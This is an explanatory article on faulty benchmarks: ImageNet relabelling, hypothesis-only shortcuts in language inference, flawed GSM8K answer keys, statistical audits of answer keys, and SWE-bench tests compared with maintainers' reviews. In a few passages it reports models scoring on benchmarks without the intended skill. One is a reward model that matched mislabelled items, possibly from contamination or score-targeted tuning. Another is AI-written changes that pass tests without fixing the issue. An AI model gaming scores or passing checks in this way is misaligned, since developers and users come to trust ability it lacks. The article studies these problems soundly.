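| ObjectNet (objects in varied settings) | 5.3% | 9.0% | 436 | 2.3% |
| CounterAnimal (a test for spurious features) | 2.0% | 4.8% | 293 | 2.2% |

The team calls these figures lower bounds, but that is true only if the two models are wrong together as often on the new pictures as on ImageNet. This is doubtful for ImageNet-A, which consists of pictures that image classifiers often get wrong. It is also doubtful for sketches, because even within ImageNet both models are less accurate on toys and drawings than on other single-label pictures. Any extra shared mistakes would count as label errors.

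The comparison is also weakened by a difference in labelling: the 2026 labels allow several answers per image, while a dataset such as ImageNet-V2 records only one. If both models name a second object in an ImageNet-V2 picture, the method counts the recorded label as an error, although it is only incomplete. ImageNet-V2 has many images with more than one correct label, so this could explain a good part of its 436 counted errors.

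Volkov and colleagues also conclude that the derived datasets amplify ImageNet's errors, because disagreement is 1.7 to 5.8 times higher on them than on ImageNet. But they measured the disagreement on ImageNet against corrected labels. To show amplification, they would have to compare the derived datasets with ImageNet's original labels.

### Do suggested labels favour the models that suggest them?

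Suggested labels that steer annotators can give two equally good models different scores. Suppose each model gives a valid answer for 90% of images, and annotators record 98% of the valid answers that were suggested to them but only 70% of those that weren't. If all of the first model's valid answers were suggested, it scores 88.2%. If a tenth of the second model's valid answers were not, it scores 85.7%.

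ReImageNet reduced the problem by offering annotators 20 names, which left out few valid answers, and by letting them add any class themselves. Volkov and colleagues still warn that judging labels by agreement among models could build the tendencies of current models into the benchmark.

The risk is greater when agreement between models replaces human review, as it did for about half of the images in ReaL. Beyer and colleagues found that their six models proposed 97.1% of the labels experts chose, but the experts were choosing from labels suggested by a larger group of 19 models. If none of the 19 suggested a label for an object, the test couldn't count that label as missing.

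Later checks found omissions in ReaL. In *Unlocking ImageNet’s Multi-Object Nature*, Chen, Harun and Kanan (2026) estimated that 64% of the 3,163 images without a ReaL label contain an ImageNet object. The estimate is rough because it comes from one reviewer who checked 50 of the images. A better test of any relabelling would be to have people label a few hundred images without suggestions and count what the main procedure had missed.

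### Definitions that fit only the test pictures

ReImageNet's definitions describe the validation pictures, but supervised models learned the classes from the training pictures, where "canoe" mostly means a canoe. Suppose annotators redefine the class as "kayak", and a test picture labelled "paddle" also shows a canoe. A supervised model that answers "canoe" would be marked wrong, even though it used the class as its training labels taught it.

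Names matter even more for models that match pictures to text. In tests by Kisel and colleagues in 2024, OpenCLIP recognised 48% of the validation pictures in the "canoe" class when the class was named "canoe" and 100% when it was named "kayak".

Whether the new definitions are unfair depends on what the score is for. Someone choosing a system to identify boats needs to know that it calls kayaks canoes, whatever the reason. But someone comparing two training methods may not want to penalise either for learning the labels it received. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that their names and definitions may not suit the training set. The effect on total scores is limited because their annotators accepted 88% of the original labels.

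Some differences between the training and validation sets come from the pictures themselves rather than from how the labels are defined. Kisel and colleagues found that 34 of the 50 validation pictures labelled "planetarium" show the same building in Buenos Aires, while the training pictures show a much wider range of planetariums. All 34 labels are correct, so the only remedy is to collect new pictures.

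Kisel and colleagues also confirmed that 797 validation images have exact copies in the training set, always under a different label, evidently because ImageNet's builders removed copies only within each class. A model that remembers the training label is therefore marked wrong on the validation copy. When they left out these images and 29 pairs of copies within the validation set, EfficientNetV2's top-1 accuracy rose from 85.6% to 86.6%. New labels can fix such a case if both labels are valid, but not if the training label is wrong.

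### A cleaner test of the wrong thing

Correct labels can also give people too much confidence in a benchmark that doesn't match their task. ReImageNet keeps ImageNet's classes. More than a tenth of them are dog breeds, one is "iPod", and the photographs date from 2012 or earlier. No relabelling would make ReImageNet a better test for eye disease. Volkov and colleagues give a similar warning about their own work.

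The boxes and marks help in part, because they let researchers test narrower abilities. For example, EfficientNetV2 is 9.8 points less accurate on toys, drawings and other imitations than on single-label images in general. Knowing this is useful to someone who cares about that weakness, but the boxes and marks don't add new kinds of pictures to the benchmark.

### Relabelling the training set

If models learn ImageNet's quirks from its training labels, correcting only the test labels doesn't remove the cause of the misalignment. Having people relabel the 1.28 million training images would cost too much, so researchers have used models to do it.

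Beyer and colleagues took the simplest approach and removed suspect images from the training set. They divided the set into ten parts, trained a model on nine, and compared its predictions with the labels in the tenth. They repeated this for every part and kept the roughly 90% of images where the prediction matched the label. They also tried a training objective that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so a model can predict several classes at once.

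In *Re-labeling ImageNet*, Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021) focused more on which part of a picture a label describes. Models are usually trained on random crops of each picture, and they estimate that 8% of these crops miss the labelled object completely. They used EfficientNet-L2 to predict classes at 225 positions in every training image, then trained new models on the predictions for the part shown in each crop. Although EfficientNet-L2 had learned from single labels, it can still predict several classes. If half of the similar pictures in its training set are labelled "ox" and half "barn", its training loss is lowest when it gives each a probability of 50%.

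Chen and colleagues first used a model trained without labels to find regions likely to be separate objects. They trained a small classifier on the regions that best matched the original label, then applied the classifier to every region. According to the supplement to *Unlocking ImageNet’s Multi-Object Nature*, 20.5% of the training images received at least two confident labels.

The table shows results for ResNet-50. The studies trained it differently, so only rows from the same study are comparable.

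| Study | Training labels | Accuracy, 2012 labels | Accuracy, ReaL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues, 900 passes | original | 75.9% | 81.6% |
| | suspect images removed | 77.4% | 83.3% |
| | suspect images removed, yes-or-no objective | 78.5% | 84.1% |
| Yun and colleagues | original | 77.5% | 83.6% |
| | machine labels for each part of the image | 78.9% | 85.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, 100 passes | original | 77.6% | 84.1% |
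| | machine labels plus the original | 77.8% | 84.7% |
| | machine labels only | 77.3% | 84.6% |

Longer training had lowered ResNet-152's ReaL accuracy even as its top-1 accuracy rose, and Beyer's results help explain why. With the cleaned images and the new objective, increasing training from 90 to 270 passes raised its ReaL accuracy from 84.6% to 85.2%. Some of the extra training had probably fitted the original model to bad labels.

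Correcting wrong labels explains at most part of the gains in the second study. When Yun and colleagues replaced each original label with a single machine-made label for the whole picture, accuracy stayed at 77.5%. Allowing several labels raised it to 78.5%, and using one label for each part raised it to 78.4%. Some of the improvement may also come from learning from a stronger model, whether or not the original labels were wrong. The quality of that model matters, because labels from the weaker EfficientNet-B1 reduced accuracy to 76.1%.

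The method also made ResNet-50 depend less on backgrounds. The model's accuracy rose from 25.9% to 34.6% on a test that pairs objects with misleading backgrounds. This supports the idea that whole-image labels teach models to use the surrounding scene.

The last row of the table shows the trade-off that misalignment would produce. Without the original labels, ResNet-50 got slightly worse at matching the 2012 labels and slightly better at matching ReaL. The differences are only 0.3 and 0.5 points, so they are weak evidence on their own. Chen's larger gains, up to 2.0 points on ReaL and 4.2 on COCO, came from longer training and other models. COCO is a separate benchmark in which pictures have several labels.

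None of these methods can reliably correct a mistake that most of the training labels share. The models that produced the new labels had learned from ImageNet's labels. If most training pictures of a sidewinder are labelled "Saharan horned viper", a model will probably repeat the mistake when it relabels them.

### Why papers still report the 2012 labels

The main reason is that researchers have more than a decade of top-1 results on the original labels, and multi-label scores can't be compared with them. Kisel and colleagues describe every repair as a trade-off between correctness and compatibility with old results. For instance, new pictures of planetariums would make the test more representative, but new scores would no longer be comparable with old ones.

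Researchers also haven't agreed on replacement labels. The existing reannotations disagree about many images. Volkov and colleagues are still revising theirs and invite corrections from the public, so anyone reporting a score would have to name the version of the labels. Researchers are under little pressure to choose one set, since the best models mostly keep their order under new labels and the supervised models in the 2026 comparison gained at most 1.2 points.

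Reporting scores on both the old and new labels would avoid most of the difficulty. Both sets cover the same images, so researchers only need to run a model once to get both scores. Older models are harder to rescore if nobody has kept their predictions or the models themselves. Kisel and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the field might end up with several scoring methods and several sets of labels.

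## Do question-answering benchmarks for language models have the same fault?

Yes, some benchmarks for language models give points to a model that lacks the skill they are meant to test, and some mark a sensible answer wrong. Relabelling can fix a wrong answer key, but it doesn't help when the recorded answers are correct and a model can guess them from the wording.

### Answering from half the question

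The best-known example of guessing from the wording comes from natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they are related. The label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, "contradiction" if it makes the hypothesis definitely false, and "neutral" if the hypothesis might be true. A model that sees only the hypothesis should not be able to tell which label is correct.

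Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier that was given only the hypothesis from each pair in SNLI, a widely used inference dataset. Its only inputs were the words and pairs of neighbouring words in that hypothesis. It chose the right label for 67.0% of the test pairs, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%.

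The clues came from the way the dataset's builders had collected the sentences. They showed each premise to a crowd worker, who wrote three hypotheses, one for each label. The workers seem to have relied on a few habits:

- For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument".
- For a neutral sentence, they added something the premise didn't mention, such as a reason beginning with "because" or an adjective like "tall" or "sad".
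- For a contradiction, they often used "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The word "cat" was another sign of contradiction, probably because so many premises described pictures of dogs.

The instructions probably encouraged some of these habits. Their example of an entailed sentence was "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" turned out to be typical of entailment.

The team found the cue words by calculating, for each word and label,

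log [ *p*(word, label) / (*p*(word) × *p*(label)) ].

The fraction divides how often the word and label occur together by how often they would if they were unrelated. Suppose a word appears in 1% of all hypotheses, 90% of the hypotheses containing it are contradictions, and a third of all hypotheses are contradictions. The fraction is then 0.009/(0.01 × 0.333), or 2.7. Even the strongest cue words were fairly rare, so the classifier must have combined many small clues. Length was another clue, since neutral sentences tended to be long and entailed ones short.

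### How much the clues helped real models

Gururangan and colleagues then tested three models that read both sentences. They called a test pair "easy" if the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled it correctly and "hard" if it hadn't. The table shows the results for DIIN, the most accurate of the three. MultiNLI is a similar dataset with more varied text, and its second test set uses kinds of text that don't appear in the training data.

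| Test set | Most common label | Hypothesis only | DIIN, all pairs | DIIN, easy pairs | DIIN, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |
| MultiNLI, familiar text | 35.4% | 53.9% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |
| MultiNLI, new text | 35.2% | 52.3% | 76.5% | 86.8% | 64.4% |

The team concluded that models relied heavily on the clues and that researchers had overestimated the models' ability. The table supports the second conclusion better than the first. On the hard pairs, the classifier's clues point to the wrong label, so a model that followed only those clues would score close to zero. DIIN scored 72.7% on SNLI's hard pairs, so it must have used something else, presumably the premise. Hard pairs may also be difficult for other reasons, such as unusual wording, so the clues needn't explain the whole 21-point difference.

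The problem extended beyond two datasets. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) tested ten, and on six a model that saw only the hypothesis did significantly better than always choosing the most common label. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), the clues inflate scores when the test data resemble the training data. The two usually are similar because dataset builders tend to collect them in the same way. As a test of labelling habits, ImageNet-V2 had the same weakness.

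Deleting the easy pairs doesn't solve the problem. If researchers remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word then signals that a sentence is *not* a contradiction. They also lose good questions, such as those that rely on a dog being an animal. Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing the clues across the labels instead, or changing the instructions so that workers write more varied sentences.

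### Shortcuts in newer benchmarks

There is much less evidence about such shortcuts in the benchmarks of 2025 and 2026. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses a hypothesis-only model to show that "non-trivial accuracy" is possible without the premise, but it studies the same older task, natural language inference.

The older classifiers learned the clues from thousands of labelled examples in each dataset's training set. A general-purpose language model usually hasn't trained on examples written by the workers who wrote the test questions, so it has less opportunity to learn their habits. But its training data may have included the test questions themselves. Bean and colleagues note that models did significantly worse on new questions resembling those in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and think that this kind of contamination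 has probably raised scores.

Questions can also be easier than the skill they are meant to test. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers.

### Faulty questions in GSM8K and other benchmarks

When models reach about 95% on a benchmark, researchers often call it "saturated" and assume that the remaining errors come from bad questions or wrong answers in the answer key. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, February 2025) tested this assumption. It came from the same MIT group as the 2020 ImageNet study.

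They took questions from fifteen benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, logic and reading, and gave them to leading models of the time. They then inspected every question that at least one model had missed. If the question was clear but the recorded answer was wrong, they corrected the answer. If the question itself was faulty, they removed it. (One benchmark asked about pictures, and for that one they relabelled every question.)

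One faulty GSM8K problem starts with ten stalls of 20 cows each. A man then buys 40 more cows and divides them equally among "the twenty stalls". The question is how many cows are in eight of the stalls, which nobody can work out without knowing how many stalls there are.

Another GSM8K problem exposed a real failure. Christina needs 0.75 gift bags for each guest she invites, because a quarter of guests don't turn up. She invites 16 friends, so she needs 12 bags, which cost $24 at $2 each. Ten models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, answered $18, which is the result of subtracting the missing guests twice.

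The table shows five of the benchmarks. The last column gives the share of the models' original errors that disappeared after the team cleaned each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Questions | Removed | Answer corrected | Errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 48% |
| MMLU (high-school mathematics part) | 270 | 2 | 0 | 5% |
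| TabFact (statements about tables) | 200 | 27 | 3 | 75% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 10% |

The usual assumption about saturated benchmarks therefore held for SVAMP but not for Winograd. Faults caused most of the errors in eight of the 14 text benchmarks, but no model answered every remaining question correctly.

Removing the faults also made it easier to see patterns in the real failures. For example, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. When the team wrote similar problems whose answers were prime numbers, the model made this mistake 20% of the time. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so current models may not fail in the same ways.

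### Is 5% or 9% of GSM8K faulty?

Vendrow and colleagues put GSM8K's error rate at 5% in their text, but their table lists 26 questions removed and one corrected out of 300, which is 9%. The higher figure fits better with their statement that GSM8K has a higher percentage of faulty questions than leading models got wrong, which was then about 3% to 5%. With a random sample of 300, the rate for the full benchmark could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 13%.

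Models could score 95% or more even though 9% of the questions are faulty, because a model can still give the recorded answer to a faulty question. On average, the models missed 10.1 of the 300 questions before the cleaning and 5.2 after it, so only about five of the average model's errors were on the 27 faulty questions. It gave the recorded answer to the other 22 or so.

Researchers can't correct a score by adding the percentage of faulty questions to it, because a model may already match the recorded answers to some of them. Some faulty questions have an obvious intended reading. One asks how many fish two children caught, and the recorded answer counts their starfish and sea horses. Vendrow and colleagues removed this question because a starfish may not count as a fish, but a model that adds up all the animals matches the recorded answer. In other cases, a model may have memorised the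 answer.

### Faults that no model reveals

Vendrow and colleagues inspected only questions that at least one model had missed, so they could not catch a flawed question if every model matched the recorded answer. This can happen when all the models read an ambiguous question the same way, make the same mistake as the person who recorded the answer, or have seen that answer during training. The team therefore describes its counts as lower bounds.

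How many faults the method misses depends on how independent the models are. If each model disagrees with a faulty key with probability *q*, and *k* models answer independently, the chance that none of them reveals the fault is

(1 − *q*)^*k*.

With *q* = 0.2, roughly the rate on GSM8K's known faults, ten models would miss about 11% of the faulty questions. If the ten always gave identical answers, they would miss 80%. Real models fall in between, because they learn from similar data. People could check this directly by reviewing a random sample of the questions that every model got "right", much as Northcutt's team did with the ImageNet pictures its method had not flagged.

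Difficult questions are also harder for humans to review. Vendrow's team could itself judge school mathematics, but expects future versions to need costly experts. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of expert-level questions, cites a July 2025 analysis by the research organisation FutureHouse. According to the analysis's title, about 30% of the benchmark's chemistry and biology answers are "likely wrong".

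### What item response theory adds

Another way to find bad keys is to look at which models disagree with them. Stronger models should match a correct key more often than weaker ones do, so a key they match less often is suspect. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) applied this idea to the answers of 114 models.

Item response theory is a set of statistical models for exams. It estimates the ability of each person, or here each language model, together with the properties of each question. In the version that Land and Bikel use, the probability that a model matches the key is

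*c* + (*d* − *c*) × σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)).

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A very weak model matches the answer key with probability *c*, and a very strong one with probability *d*.

They first estimated each model's ability from questions on which better models generally did better. They then fitted two curves to each question, one with *d* fixed at 1 and the other at 0. The table shows what these curves predict for a two-option question with *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.5.

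| Model's ability | Chance of matching the key if *d* = 1 | Chance of matching the key if *d* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| weak (*θ* = −2) | 56% | 44% |
| average (*θ* = 0) | 75% | 25% |
| strong (*θ* = 2) | 94% | 6% |

The score for each question is

Δℓ = ℓ(*d* = 0) − ℓ(*d* = 1),

where ℓ is the average log-likelihood, a measure of how well a curve fits the models' actual answers. A positive score means that the falling curve fits better, so the question goes on a list for review. The method estimates ability from the same keys that it is testing, so it works only if most of them are right.

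Land and Bikel checked 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Some were factual multiple-choice questions, and others came from preference benchmarks, in which a model picks the best of several replies to a request. Their method flagged 874 items, of which 81% were mislabelled or had more than one defensible answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspect items, 95% were mislabelled, leaving out those with more than one defensible answer.

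These percentages rely on the judgement of GPT-5.4, which read other models' arguments for and against each answer key, so they partly measure agreement among strong models. The team reviewed the most suspect items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 had caught many real faults, though it sometimes defended a key when either answer was reasonable. A simpler method, counting how many of the ten strongest models reject the key, did nearly as well, and 91.5% of the 200 items it ranked most suspect were mislabelled. Most of the benefit evidently comes from consulting strong models, and the statistical model adds a little more.

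### How the wrong keys arose

In one of the flagged questions, Marin and his neighbour Nancy each eat four apples a day, and the task is to work out how many they eat together in 30 days. The correct answer is 240, but the answer key has 150 because the original GSM8K solution counted only one apple a day for Nancy. When other researchers turned GSM8K into a multiple-choice test, they copied the mistake, and 240 isn't among the options.

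A rule for constructing questions can produce many faults at once. RM-Bench, a preference benchmark, tests whether style sways models, so its hardest questions pair a short, supposedly correct reply with a long one that contains an error. But some of the short replies are useless. For example, the "correct" reply to a request for a program only restates the task in one sentence, while the "wrong" reply contains a working program. The method flagged 32% of the items it analysed in the hardest set of chat questions.

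Land and Bikel flagged only five (0.4%) of the 1,296 GSM8K questions they analysed, whereas Vendrow and colleagues found 9% faulty. The audits used different criteria, and neither figure is a full count of GSM8K's faults. Vendrow's team removed ambiguous or contradictory questions even if most models' answers matched the key. Land and Bikel's method flags a question only when stronger models tend to choose an answer other than the key, and its multiple-choice format may hide some ambiguity by limiting the possible answers.

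Their method also can't find a wrong key that matches every model's answer. Before fitting the curves, they removed 1,685 items on which all the generative models (those that write answers rather than only score them) gave the same answer. In most of these, that answer matched the key. In 27 it didn't, and the team checked these by hand and judged 22 mislabelled and five a matter of taste.

The method can also flag a correct answer key when strong models share a misconception. It flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark written by experts and checked by two others. Land and Bikel treat the keys to these six questions as correct and suggest that weaker models guessed almost at random while stronger ones settled on a plausible wrong answer. A high score is therefore a reason to review a question, but not enough reason to change its key.

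### A model that agreed with the wrong labels

Land and Bikel also found a recent case in which a reward model may have gained points without the intended skill. Reward models score replies so that developers can train other models to write better ones. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the recorded label on 78% of the preference items flagged as mislabelled, compared with 38% for similar models. The method partly causes low agreement, because it flags items whose labels strong models reject, but that applies to the other reward models as well.

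This result resembles that of classifiers trained on ImageNet, which tend to reproduce labels that people reject. The model may have seen the benchmark's labels in its training data, which included 40 million pairs of replies from public sources. Or its developers may have chosen data or settings that happened to raise its scores on these benchmarks. Without access to the training data, Land and Bikel couldn't tell which explanation was right, or rule out a third, that the model had learned preferences similar to those of the benchmark's builders.

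### Right once or right every time

Even with a correct answer key, a benchmark can misrepresent how dependable a model is. *Humanity's First Exam*, released in November 2026 by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, contains 544 prompts that most people find easy. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word. The prompts form 136 families of four closely related questions, and the team tested 18 models on them repeatedly.

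On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and the variants within a family, their average fell to 85.8%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, at 92.4%. All five got full marks on a more generous measure, which counts at least one success in several attempts, so they can evidently do these tasks, though not every time.

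Some of the fall is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). The 3% error rate alone explains this lower score, which shows how those errors affect someone who needs a model to work every time.

Vendrow and colleagues' study found many mistakes in simple word problems, but errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers on the new test. Giving models more time to reason helps much less with images than with text.

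Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, which makes models look less dependable than they would be on easy questions in general. Selecting questions this way can also raise the share of faulty ones. Suppose that 2% of draft questions have a wrong answer key, and that models miss 90% of those but only 10% of the rest. About 16% of the questions that models miss will then have a wrong key. The actual share is probably much lower, because the team required every question to be simple enough for a person to answer without special knowledge, which makes mistakes in the key easier to spot.

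Ambiguity is harder to exclude. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs "in the forefront" of a picture have no steam rising from them. If it isn't clear which mugs are in the forefront, a model that changes its answer will look unreliable even though the question is at fault.

### Common weaknesses in 445 benchmark papers

Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, the latest from 2024, to find out how common such weaknesses are. They used keywords and an automated filter to narrow these to 522, from which 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. About half of the 445 papers offered evidence of construct validity. This evidence could be as little as a reason to think the tasks resemble real ones.

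Several common practices make the faults described above more likely or harder to notice. At least 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching for some of their scoring, so a correct answer in different words could be marked wrong. For example, the recorded answer to one reading question in Vendrow and colleagues' study is "Salma Hayek Pinault", so an exact match would reject "Salma Hayek".

Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. On a benchmark of 300 questions, a score of 95% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, not counting any errors in the answer key. A one-point lead on such a benchmark is weak evidence that one model is better.

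The percentages in the review are approximate. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers and agreed moderately (kappa = 0.52). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences.

One possible remedy for weak benchmarks is to combine many of them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) estimates a model's underlying abilities from its scores on a large collection of benchmarks, since the problems with each one should matter less when there are many. This works best if the benchmarks have different faults. But 42.6% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review reused data from earlier ones, and an error copied from one benchmark into several others won't average out.

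## Would people accept the code that passes coding benchmarks?

Open-source maintainers who reviewed changes written by AI models from 2024 and 2025 rejected more than half of the ones that had passed a benchmark's tests. They also rejected a third of the human-written changes that the same projects had once accepted, so some of the disagreement between maintainers and tests comes from how strict or inconsistent reviewers are. The tests also fail some code that works.

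### How SWE-bench scores a change

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the best-known benchmark of this kind, collected 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects. Each problem starts from an issue, a bug report or request posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. A programmer had already resolved the issue with a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review before merging it into the code. The model gets the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own change.

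A program then runs two sets of tests that the model can't see. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass with the original fix. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the fix, and check that the model's change hasn't broken anything else. The model solves the problem only if its change passes every test. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems.

The tests play the role of ImageNet's labels and stand in for the maintainers' judgement. But programmers wrote them to check one particular fix, not to separate every good solution from every bad one.

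OpenAI tried to remove the unfair problems in 2024. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three people judging each. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for unclear descriptions. In one problem, a user had reported that a function ignored one of its settings. The test required a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had chosen in a later discussion, which the model couldn't see. OpenAI discarded any problem in which even one reviewer found a serious fault, and kept 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

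### What the maintainers accepted

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a test of how well scores on SWE-bench Verified match maintainers' decisions. Four active maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who or what wrote them. The changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR counted all changes that failed the tests as rejected.

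Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's result by that figure:

adjusted acceptance = share of problems with an accepted change / 0.68.

If the maintainers accept a model's changes on 34% of the problems, its adjusted score is 50%. The automatic scores need no adjustment, because all the original human fixes pass the tests. On average, the automatic score was 34.9 points above the maintainers' acceptance rate before the adjustment and 24.2 points above it afterwards. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the problems and that the maintainers accepted its changes on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

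The adjustment is rough because the baseline comes from only 47 human-written changes. The true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's published margins don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human-written changes, which were already part of their projects. That would have raised the baseline and exaggerated the gap.

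The gap also varied by project, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so it is unclear whether pytest has higher standards or had a stricter reviewer.

METR does not conclude that the models can't write acceptable code. Each agent (a model working on the code by itself) had one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. Better instructions or a round of feedback might have fixed many of the rejected changes. But a score of 60% doesn't mean that a model can resolve 60% of a project's issues without further help.

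It isn't clear whether the gap is growing. Automatic scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance, but the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

### Why they rejected changes that had passed

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejection: the change didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality, such as being long-winded or not following the project's conventions. SWE-bench's tests were never meant to measure code quality, but they should have caught the first two problems.

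The mix of reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more passing changes that didn't fix the issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was weaker than the Claude models. METR found a similar gap when it counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, so fussiness about style can't explain the whole gap.

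Stronger tests also expose many faulty changes. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used language models to add tests to about half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. They first wrote tests for relevant code that the original tests never ran. Then they generated changes that were wrong but still passed, and added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 19.8% of 11,041 previously passing changes from the 30 top-ranked systems. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

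Some of these rejections are debatable. One task in Django, a framework for building websites, was to change how the program passes a database password to another program. The original fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five AI-written changes left out this step and passed, because the original test used only a text password. They failed when Yu and colleagues tried a number. But their summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so reviewers might disagree about whether the failure is a bug or an unstated requirement.

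### Results for newer models

The newest model METR tested dates from 2025. Evidence on later models comes mainly from FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe how maintainers of 36 projects wrote down what they would require of a change before merging it. A change that fails any essential requirement scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on which criteria it meets and how much weight each has.

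In one task, the model has to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines the old way. The output is identical, so the code would pass a test of behaviour. It fails the maintainer's criteria because the warning would split in two if anyone later changed where the function sends its output.

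The table shows some of the results from Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October with larger tasks and stricter criteria.

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

These scores aren't acceptance rates and can't be compared with METR's. The tasks are harder, a change can earn partial credit, and the models' answers are marked by tests and by language models following the written criteria, rather than by the maintainers. The scores suggest that current models still often fall short of maintainers' standards on difficult work, but they don't show how often a maintainer would reject an ordinary fix. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, one maintainer, de Icaza (2026), reports that over the past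 year AI-written fixes went from plainly wrong to roughly right.

### Maintainers make mistakes too

A maintainer's approval is better evidence of good code than a passed test, but it isn't a guarantee. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Cognition's reviewers often found overlooked cases in the merged code, and in one project they found a security hole.

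*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) follows 6,774 AI-written changes after real projects had merged them. The odds that a change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high as for human-written changes in the same projects. If 10% of the human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the AI changes would. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines 30 merged changes that were supposed to make programs faster. Only 18 did, while nine brought no significant gain or made things worse.

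Rejection is also an imperfect signal of code quality. According to *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), some AI-written fixes go unmerged because of timing or a project's workflow. METR avoided this problem by asking maintainers only about the code.

### Correct code that fails

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that the benchmark still rejected good solutions. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems.

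Tests were too narrow in 35.5% of the 138 problems because they required one particular way of writing the solution. One problem was to make pylint, a tool for checking Python code, read type hints (notes on what kind of data a function expects). The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original programmer created but the problem description doesn't mention. A correct solution that uses a different function name fails before the tests can check whether it works.

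In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't ask for. For example, a pull request for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three bugs in one function. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the bug in the description and failed the tests for the other two.

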